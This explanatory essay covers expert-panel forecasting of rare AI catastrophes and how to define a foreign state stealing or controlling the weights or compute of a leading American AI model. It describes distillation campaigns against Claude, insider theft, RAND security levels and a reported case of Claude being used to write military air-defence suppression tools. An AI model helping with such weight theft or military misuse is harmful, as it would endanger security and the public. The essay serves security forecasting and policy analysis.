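# Expert panels and the probability of rare AI and geopolitical catastrophes

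## What an expert panel's probability is

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as numbers and give their reasons. Governments, research institutes and companies use it when a decision depends on an event that has rarely or never happened, so there are too few past cases to estimate its probability. In AI policy, such events include a foreign state taking control of a leading AI model or the computing sites that run it, and a catastrophe involving AI that kills a tenth of humanity. An organiser recruits a panel, asks every member the same question, and usually publishes the median answer as the panel's probability.

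Suppose a minister asks how likely it is that a foreign state will hold the weights of a leading American AI model by the end of 2030. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model work. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which is why RAND, an American research institute, has studied what it would take to protect it. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In December the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). The forecasting website Metaculus has hosted a nearly identical question,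 about weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030.

For some risks, analysts can estimate a probability by counting past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, using the years 1970 to 2007. That works because the record is long and people mostly agree on what counts as such a death. There are hardly any cases of stolen model weights to count. In February 2026 Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups of the kind that states run (SecurityBrief UK, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, 2026). It had seen a rise in distillation, in which someone queries a model through its ordinary public access and trains another model on the answers. By September the NSA, CISA and the FBI were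 warning that China-based AI companies do this to American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Distillation doesn't involve taking a file, but an analyst who doesn't count it as theft has roughly no past cases to work from, instead of plenty.

Even a record with no known thefts leaves the probability of one very uncertain. A rule from the mathematician Laplace assumes that every yearly rate is equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, it gives the chance of at least one in the next *k* years as *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). Three hypothetical starting dates for the record give very different chances over the next four years. Starting three years ago gives 4/8, or 50%, and starting six years ago gives 4/11, or 36%. Starting thirty years ago, on the reasoning that spies were trying to steal software long before chatbots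 existed, gives 4/35, or 11%. The rule also assumes that each year is much like the last, which is a poor description of AI. And the record would omit any theft that nobody noticed.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A panellist's probability instead measures how strongly that person expects the event, given what he or she knows. Statisticians call this reading of probability Bayesian. Two careful people with different information can assign probabilities of 2% and 10% to the same event without either making an arithmetic error.

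A panellist who states a probability still commits herself to other judgements. Suppose she tells the minister there is a 2% chance that a foreign state will get the weights by 2030 (this figure and the others in the next few paragraphs are invented). A ticket that pays £100 if this happens should then be worth about £2 to her. She must also put the chance of it not happening at 98%. If she said 99%, a bookmaker could sell her a £100 ticket on each outcome for £101 in all and keep £1 whatever happened. She must also give at least 2% to any wider event, such as a foreign state getting the weights by 2035, or anyone getting them unlawfully by 2030, provided that any foreign state getting them would count as unlawful.

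The panellist can also express the same belief as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Odds make it easy to work out how much new evidence should change the probability. If an intercepted message is five times as likely to turn up when a theft is coming as when none is, she multiplies her odds by five to get 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%.

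An expert who gave an event a 2% probability in 2026 may have made a sensible estimate even if the event happens, because 2% allows for that. One event cannot settle whether the estimate was sensible. Her estimates can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If she has said 2% about two hundred separate events and four of them happened, she is well calibrated at that level, but she is not if twenty happened.

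A numerical probability commits a forecaster to much more than a word like "unlikely" does. Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the standard example. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who worked on the CIA's National Intelligence Estimates, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. In 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly took the phrase to mean better odds than that.

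Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a one-off event can have a probability. Mellers and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes as sceptics, along with the reply that every event is unique in some way and everything depends on how one defines the class it belongs to. Kent liked odds, but when the evidence gave no basis for them, perhaps because the other side had not yet made up its mind, he wanted the estimator to write "possible" and quote none. The minister's question could well be such a case.

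One reason to ask for a number is that a minister will act on some guess anyway, and a guess nobody has written down is hard to argue with. *The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) points out that leaders who choose a foreign policy are already predicting that its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. Another reason is that forecasters did well in tournaments on one-off political events. The winning team's combined forecasts fell on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Rounding the best forecasters' numbers to the nearest ten points made them less accurate, so the fine distinctions were informative. But those events were resolved while the tournaments were still running, so the result is little evidence of whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1% over decades. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think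 about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the AI panels, says, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

### Panels, models, markets and polls

A panel estimate combines several people's degrees of belief about one event. It is usually the panel median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. For example, if five panellists answered 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%, the median would be 2% and the average would be 7.7%.

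Unlike a panel, a model such as one for hurricanes uses fixed equations to turn inputs into a probability. Anyone who runs it again with the same inputs gets the same answer, or nearly the same if the model draws random numbers. People used their judgement earlier, when they chose the equations and inputs. AI forecasting systems have blurred the distinction between models and panels. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, in July 2026, for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it returned 7% and an explanation. That looks much like a panellist's answer, but running one system ten times does not replace asking ten panellists, because all ten runs share whatever errors the system has.

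When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 4 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 4%. Traders with more money move the price further, and for an event years away it also reflects the cost of tying money up until then. Traders don't have to give reasons, whereas the organiser of an expert panel can ask members to explain their estimates and decides how much each member counts.

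The most harmful mistake is to confuse a panel's probability with an opinion poll result, which is easy to do because both come from asking many experts. A poll reports the share of experts who give a particular answer. If a hundred experts each think an event has a 40% chance, a poll that asks whether they expect it will report 0%, and if each moves to 60%, it will report 100%. Percentages from expert surveys may be shares of this kind, so the reader has to check. Examples of such surveys are the one of geostrategists about the decade ahead in *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the one of foreign policy experts in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The same report can contain both kinds of percentage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that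 23% of its experts expected AI to saturate a certain mathematics benchmark by 2030, which is a share of people, and that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, which is a probability.

### From Delphi to the AI panels

The practice goes back to RAND in the early Cold War. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Over several rounds of questionnaires, the range of answers narrowed from 50–5,000 to 167–360 (Heise, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). They called the method Delphi, and Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists its three features as anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's opinion.

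Nuclear engineers also lacked past cases to work from. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a severe accident from the failure rates of individual parts and operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed a successor study in 1990 that used formal expert panels for quantities that tests and models could not settle.

In intelligence work, Kent proposed assigning numbers to five grades of likelihood, from about 7% for "almost certainly not" to about 93% for "almost certain", but his proposal met mostly with inertia. The US National Intelligence Council did not recommend a seven-point scale with a range of probabilities for each phrase until November 2015.

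IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events and called the most accurate 2% of each year's participants superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, had collected experts' probabilities for nuclear proliferation and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked those probabilities against up to 25 years of history in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

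Two Forecasting Research Institute projects supply most of the current numbers about AI catastrophes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts since June 2025, and its first paper describes 339 of them, from industry, universities and policy. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public, and in 2026 it began repeating earlier questions to track how the answers change.

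Many of LEAP's figures are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else is true. For example, in another Forecasting Research Institute study, on biological risk, the median expert gave a human-caused epidemic a 0.3% chance per year, and 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

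To get the overall chance of the catastrophe, which neither column gives, a panellist has to weight her estimate for each case by how likely she thinks that case is. For example, suppose she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall figure is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The panel's medians may not fit this formula, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another.

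### The choices behind the number

Anyone who runs a panel has to settle six things, in roughly the order below. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a small example, a three-hour workshop whose participants put a 34% probability on a US government project building and acquiring the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold.

1. The event. The workshop counted a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the final model. Written rules of this kind are the resolution criteria, and they can bite. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. It did not count, because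 the models were already out.

2. The question format. An organiser can fix a date and ask for a probability, or fix a probability and ask for a date. LEAP's answers on the same restriction also came out as 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

3. Discussion. Panellists may answer alone, see each other's answers, or argue. The workshop used the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi.

4. Aggregation, which is any rule that turns many answers into one. The median is the commonest. The workshop's summary says that participants gave "on average, a 34% median probability", a phrase with two rules in it.

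5. The record of reasons. A panellist's written reasons for a number are the rationale, and LEAP's experts averaged 92 words apiece. Karger thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet, and much easier to use analysts who can name the mechanisms at work.

6. Membership. The workshop had six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. On a panel of eleven the median is simply the sixth answer in order, so replacing two or three people can move it. In the XPT the choice between two kinds of member made a large difference: for a catastrophe from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' figure was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%.

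## What would count as a foreign state controlling AI weights or compute

The minister asked whether a foreign state will hold the weights of a leading American model. Officials also worry about a foreign state "controlling" advanced AI, which could mean anything from keeping a secret copy of a model to being able to switch it off for everyone else. The probabilities of these events can easily differ by a factor of ten. If an organiser asks a panel about "control" without defining it, the median answer may not be a good estimate for any of them.

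### Four meanings of control over a model

In the weakest sense, a foreign state controls a model's weights if it has a copy of them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Moving two terabytes in a month takes a steady connection of about 6 megabits per second, which is slower than most home broadband. Getting access to the file and hiding the traffic are harder.

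To run the model, a state also needs chips with enough memory to hold it. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so a three-terabyte model would need roughly three servers, which many states could obtain. Running thousands of copies at once to do hacking or research takes far more servers. A thief with enough chips can use and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner says went into training it.

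The fourth meaning of control is legal authority over the developer, which can let a state stop others from running a model even if it doesn't hold the weights. Stealing a copy doesn't give a state this power, because the developer can still use the original. For example, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers to comply with a June 2026 US order on foreign nationals' access to them, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

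The table gives one imaginary panellist's beliefs about a leading American model. The probabilities are invented.

| Meaning of "control" | What the foreign state has | Probability by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | A complete copy of the weights | 15% |
| Running | A copy, and the chips and staff to use it | 12% |
| Exclusion | The power to stop everyone else running the model, worldwide | 1% |
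| Legal authority | The right to give the developer orders about all its work | 0.5% |

The second figure can't exceed the first, because a state that runs its own copy must possess one. Suppose five panellists all hold these beliefs, and an organiser asks them for the chance of "foreign state control". Three take the phrase to mean possession and two take it to mean legal authority, so the median is 15%. If one of the three had taken it to mean legal authority instead, the median would have been 0.5%, even though the panellists' beliefs about the world were the same.

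Using a model through its ordinary commercial service does not amount to any of the four. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a case where Anthropic's Claude wrote 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. The researchers got valuable work from Claude, but they had no copy of the model, and Anthropic could close their accounts.

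### Chips, sites and rented machines

Control of compute is a little easier to define than control of weights, which can be copied. A state that takes over a data centre deprives the previous user of it. But a state could still gain control of compute in several ways.

Smuggled chips complicate a definition based on ownership. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled AI chips. So if any restricted chips in Chinese hands count, the event has already happened. It is less clear whether the Chinese state controls those chips. Lohn says the companies smuggled them in despite restrictions on the Chinese side too. China's policy has apparently been to promote domestic chips even if this leads to shortages, and the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April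 that China had bought none of the chips that the US had recently agreed to let it buy.

Other companies rent foreign hardware and use it remotely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists this as one of the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on export-controlled chips in South-East Asian data centres. The provider can end a rental contract, and a government can forbid it. Lohn suggests that the Chinese leadership may fear relying on foreign technology because someone could cut it off in a crisis. This risk is a good argument for not counting rental as control. But a training run may last only months, and the tenant can then take the new weights home and keep them, which a panel asked only about control of data centres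 would miss.

A data centre that an American company runs in an allied country is hard to classify because the host government has legal power over it. The government can inspect the building, change the law that applies to it or cut off its electricity. If having these powers counts as control, foreign states already control every American data centre abroad, and the right forecast is 100%. To get a useful forecast, the organiser has to ask whether a government will use its powers against the operator's wishes, for example by deciding for thirty days in a row who may run what on the machines.

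Physical seizure is easier to recognise because the owner of the site will usually protest. But the state may not be able to use what it seizes, since running the site takes electricity, spare parts and people who know the system. It may also fail to get any weights, because some chips can keep a model encrypted even while running it. A panel needs separate questions about compute and weights, because a state can seize compute without getting a model, or steal a model without having the compute to use it widely.

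The organiser also has to set a minimum size for the compute. It should exclude a handful of servers in a police evidence room and probably include a site that draws a hundred megawatts. Electrical power is a better measure than the number of chips, because newer chips can each do more computation and because outsiders can estimate a site's power from its substations and cooling equipment.

### Insiders, imitations and open releases

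An employee who copies the weights onto a drive has taken them from the company, but a foreign state has them only if the employee hands them over or was already working for that state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) places insiders among the most serious risks for weight theft, and describes states recruiting staff and using deception to get their own people hired for remote jobs.

A conviction for stealing AI secrets may leave open whether a foreign state obtained them. In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026, the first conviction on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. He had taken large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about Google's AI chips. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, which a prosecutor can prove without showing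 that any official received the files. If Ding had taken weights, the verdict would be enough to resolve a question about theft *for* a foreign state as yes, but might not be enough for a question about possession *by* one.

Ding took designs, and an intruder at OpenAI in 2023 took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner calls such information "algorithmic secrets" and notes that one secret may fit in a single sentence. A state with enough compute could use these secrets to train a strong model. That might worry the minister as much as the theft of a weights file, but it would not give the state control over an existing model.

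Distillation is harder to classify, because it is common and people often call it theft. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, US agencies were naming six China-based firms and four families of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Toner firmly maintains that distillation cannot be used to steal an entire model. It produces training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some steps in building a different model.

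How much that helps a developer is uncertain. CNAS cites an estimate that the three companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. It says that even one company's share would exceed, "by orders of magnitude", the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. That is a lot of data, but the difference is closer to one order of magnitude than to several. CNAS also concedes that nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of distillation from that of their own research.

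Counting only weights that someone obtained unlawfully wouldn't yet settle whether distillation counts. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether the US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid it. Congress is considering a bill against it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. If such a law passed halfway through the forecasting period, the same conduct could count in 2029 but not in 2027. It is safer to state in the criteria whether distillation counts.

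A question could instead ask whether a foreign state will be able to run a model as good as the best American one, however it obtains that model. This would cover theft, distillation and legitimate research, and may be closer to what the minister cares about. The probability depends heavily on how far behind the foreign model is allowed to be. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year, so a question that allowed a twelve-month lag would have been nearly certain to resolve yes in 2026.

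A definition of control that counts any state holding the weights fails when a developer publishes them, because every government can then have a copy and run it within days, and none can stop the others. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's models. If a leading American company published a model's weights, a question about foreign states "holding the weights" would resolve yes the same week, without any theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks like those of openly released ones, but potentially with none of the mitigations.

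### Which state, and foreign to whom

Most of the incidents so far involve companies. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, not part of the Chinese state, although the state has more power over it than the US government has over most American firms. CNAS defines adversarial distillation to include work for any entity under a foreign adversary's "jurisdiction or direction". Every company in China is under Chinese jurisdiction, but showing direction requires evidence that an official gave instructions. For a theft by a private Chinese laboratory, the choice between these tests could by itself decide how the question resolves, and specialists on China could reasonably disagree about which is more realistic.

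A state can also take control of a laboratory in its own country. If Beijing merged China's AI companies into a national project, Americans would describe it as a foreign state controlling leading models, while people in China would call it industrial policy. The workshop on a US government-led AI project forecast the same kind of event in the United States. British users may feel that they have already experienced foreign state control, because they lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 as a result of another country's government order. A panel with members from several countries therefore needs to be told whose point of view to take, and the simplest way is to name the developer's country and exclude that country's government.

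### A draft question

The following draft covers possession only. Its thresholds are suggestions, and a different organiser could defend different ones.

*Will a foreign state obtain a complete copy of the weights of a leading American AI model, without the developer's permission, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?*

1. A leading model is one that a company with its headquarters in the United States trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and first used, publicly or internally, in the twelve months before the copying. The developer must not have published the weights by then.
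2. A foreign state is any government other than that of the United States, including its armed forces and intelligence services, or anyone acting on its instructions. Being based in a country is not enough.
3. The copy must be one that the state could load and run, whether or not it has done so. Encrypted weights without the key don't count. Nor do distillation, stolen training methods or use of the developer's own service. If someone posts the weights publicly without permission, the question resolves yes.
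4. The evidence must be a public statement by the US government, a court or the developer that the copying took place and that a foreign state received the weights. Reports to that effect by two news organisations, named in advance and each relying on its own sources, also suffice. A public leak needs no evidence about who downloaded it.
5. The organiser accepts evidence published up to 31 December 2033 about copying that took place by the end of 2030. If there is none, the question resolves as "not publicly confirmed". Panellists also give a second probability, that the copying happened whether or not anyone ever finds out. Nobody scores the second one.

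The first rule includes internal models because the model most worth stealing may be one a company hasn't released. Lohn notes that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. The twelve-month limit is based on the half-year gap, because Chinese developers will probably have something comparable by the time a model is more than a year old. The 10²⁶-operation threshold comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. By 2030 it may exclude very few models, which would leave the age limit as the main restriction.

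Public leaks of model weights count because nobody could rule out that a foreign government had downloaded the file. A definition limited to espionage would exclude these leaks, so forecasts based on it should be lower.

### Thefts that nobody discloses

The fifth rule deals with the most serious weakness of any question about spying, which is that a theft may stay secret. The thief wants to hide it, the company may fear for its reputation, and an intelligence service that has detected it may keep quiet to protect its sources. Organisers usually record a "no" if they have seen no evidence by the closing date, so they may record a wrong answer and not know to correct it.

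The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights as of December 2025. A theft must be both confirmed and made public to count, and related cases suggest that this can take years. In July 2024, the New York Times reported the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. Ding was convicted more than two years after he took the last of his files.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the chance of a theft in 2027–2030 is 20%, the theft is equally likely to fall in the middle of any of the four years, and an undisclosed theft has a 25% chance of coming to light each year. A theft in mid-2027 then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.75^3.5) of coming to light in the three and a half years before the end of 2030. For a theft in mid-2030, the chance is 13%. The average over the four years is 41%, so the chance of a *publicly confirmed* theft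 by the end of 2030 is 0.20 × 0.41, or about 8%. With three more years for evidence to appear, the average rises to 75% and the chance of a confirmed theft to 15%.

A panellist who believes all this should answer 8% if the question closes in 2030. A proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, rewards that answer because the score depends on what the organiser records. The minister then reads 8% as the risk of theft, when the panellist believes it is 20%. If the panellist answers 20% instead, the minister is better informed but the panellist looks badly calibrated. Over twenty such questions, four thefts might happen and two come to light, so the panellist would have forecast 20% for events recorded 10% of the time.

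Panellists don't have to choose between estimating the probability of a confirmed theft and that of any theft, confirmed or not, if they are asked for both. Dividing the first by the second also gives the panellist's implied chance that a theft is disclosed, if false reports are rare enough to ignore. Two panellists who both give 8% for a confirmed theft may disagree sharply if one thinks thefts are rare and usually disclosed, while the other thinks they are common and usually stay secret. But nobody can ever properly check the estimate for all thefts.

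An organiser could instead let an official with a security clearance decide the outcome and announce only "yes" or "no". This would help with thefts the government knows about. But the thief would learn from a "yes" that someone had noticed, so an intelligence service seems unlikely to agree.

Disclosure rates can also change before a question resolves. Lohn describes the incident-reporting duties in California's and New York's AI laws as generic, and suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to require AI companies to report breaches. If it did, forecasts of confirmed theft should rise even if spies became no more successful.

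### LEAP's question on restricted releases

LEAP's Wave 9 survey asked about governments restricting the initial public release of an AI system, a criterion precise enough to exclude a company's decision to withhold its own model. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Panellists who expected a restriction early took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and named the EU AI Act's Article 93 powers, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected it late thought that voluntary restraint by companies would substitute for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

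The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June. In early June President Trump signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, so some panellists could have answered before it and others after. The vetting was voluntary, so the order probably would not count as a restriction. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 12 June, and the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it came too late in the models' lives to count.

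The institute treated both models as already released. That is plainly right for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released widely earlier that month. It is less clear for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had kept access tightly limited, and one could argue that its initial *public* release had yet to happen and that the directive blocked it. If the criterion had been "restricts access to an AI system", the question would probably have resolved yes two days after the survey closed, and a forecast of 50% by 2030 would have looked much too low. LEAP's wording is defensible, since stopping a release and withdrawing a product are different powers. But a minister who remembered only "50% chance that a government restricts an AI model" would have thought in June that the forecast event had happened, when under LEAP's wording it had not.

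This forecast was also about governments acting as regulators, mostly of domestic companies, with the EU as the exception. If the EU used Article 93 to keep an American model off the European market, a foreign authority would have stopped people from running that model, but only in Europe, and it would not have obtained a copy.

### Existing estimates

It is hard to find a published panel median for the probability of a foreign state taking control of American weights or compute. LEAP's wave on security and geopolitics, which preceded Wave 9, is the most likely to include one. The figures people quote instead come from other kinds of sources and mostly concern other events.

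Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) opened in June 2025 and has shown a 20% chance, based on 82 forecasters, that the government will take control of a company or project before 2029. Anyone can join Metaculus, so this is a crowd forecast rather than an expert panel's. The 20% also can't be adjusted to estimate the chance of foreign control, because the main routes to control by the US government, such as legislation or emergency powers, are not open to China.

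*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the detailed AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, describes China stealing the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027 and the US government finding out within a month. This is one author's judgement about how a single scenario would unfold, and Dean gives no probability for the theft. Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people at the leading American company in 2024 were leaking secrets to an adversary, a rate based loosely on spies in the Manhattan Project. Receiving sensitive information from those five people would still fall short of having the weights.

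Dean consulted security professionals through anonymous polls at AI security workshops and reports "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean interprets this as a sign that security was far too weak. But the share of respondents who agree in a poll isn't the probability of a theft.

An AI company's security rating describes the kinds of attack it can withstand, not the probability that a state will steal its weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that level three on RAND's scale keeps out cybercrime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. Level four protects against a standard operation by a leading state, with a budget of up to $10 million and about a hundred people. Level five protects against a state's top-priority operations, with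 up to $1 billion and about a thousand people. Dean counts a company as reaching a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt of that kind to steal the weights in under two months.

By Dean's standard, a company below level four would lose its weights to a standard state operation more than 5% of the time, which could mean 6% or 90%. The chance of a theft by 2030 also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently and are now growing, particularly because the best models help with hacking. A panellist who agrees should expect more attempts than in the past, but will have to guess how many.

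## How to ask about very small probabilities

After defining the event, the organiser has to choose how panellists will record their answers, for example as a percentage, as "1 in N" or as a mark on a line. This choice usually makes little difference for events that might well happen, but for probabilities below about 1% it can affect the answers more than anything the panellists know about AI.

### Why answers near zero are fragile

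Suppose nine panellists privately put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.2%. If the form accepts only whole percentages and they round to the nearest one, seven of them write 0 and the median is 0%. If those seven write 1% instead because they feel that 0 means "impossible", the median is 1%. A zero is also a very strong claim, because new evidence multiplies the existing odds, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

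Official vocabularies are even coarser. The guide to wording in a US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election divides the probability scale into seven equal segments, as described in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The lowest segment runs up to about 14%, so it would cover every median that LEAP's experts gave for an AI-related catastrophe, from 0.08% to 10%. Friedman's team also found that rounding 888,328 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts to seven segments made them less accurate, and this was true for a broad range of forecasters, not just the most numerate. But the finest scale they compared was whole percentages, so they didn't test distinctions below 1%.

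Many people also use a small percentage as a synonym for "unlikely". In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger told Rodriguez that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that she was an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15%.

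Estimates near zero also tend to err upwards. A panellist whose considered view is 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points, but upwards by as much as 99.9. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an "end-of-scale effect", which pushes low estimates up and high ones down. Asking about an event may itself raise the estimate. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once prompted to think about it.

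Answers also depend on which alternatives the form lists. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide up the reasons why a car might not start. When the list left out several causes, people should have moved all of the missing causes' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. One explanation is that people start from an even split between the options they see and don't adjust far enough. For example, a panellist who believes that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, but gives a tenth of the weight to an even split, would answer 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9% on a form with two boxes, "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe". If AI were one of ten boxes, she would answer 1.9%. Giving more detail about an outcome doesn't always raise the estimate, though. In other experiments, people rated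 an outcome as less likely after reading the small probability of each path to it, even when they also knew the correct total.

LEAP's scenarios for AI progress have a similar problem. Panellists could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and even in the slow scenario AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less had to pick "slow" as the best match. LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of them would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was, and the institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out. The average of 23% for rapid progress is therefore a predicted share of votes, which makes it an unreliable weight for combining the panel's slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts into one overall risk.

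### The public survey

The most striking evidence of a format effect comes from a survey the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to a summary by Bridget Williams and the institute, the respondents were largely from the UK and the US. In the first questionnaire, which took answers as percentages, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and extinction caused by AI a 2% chance.

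These answers were close to the tournament participants' answers, and Karger's first thought was that the team could have asked random people on the internet instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median probability of extinction as 6% from any cause and 3% from AI. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 0.38%.

The organisers then gave the same people a different form. It listed ten familiar chances, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

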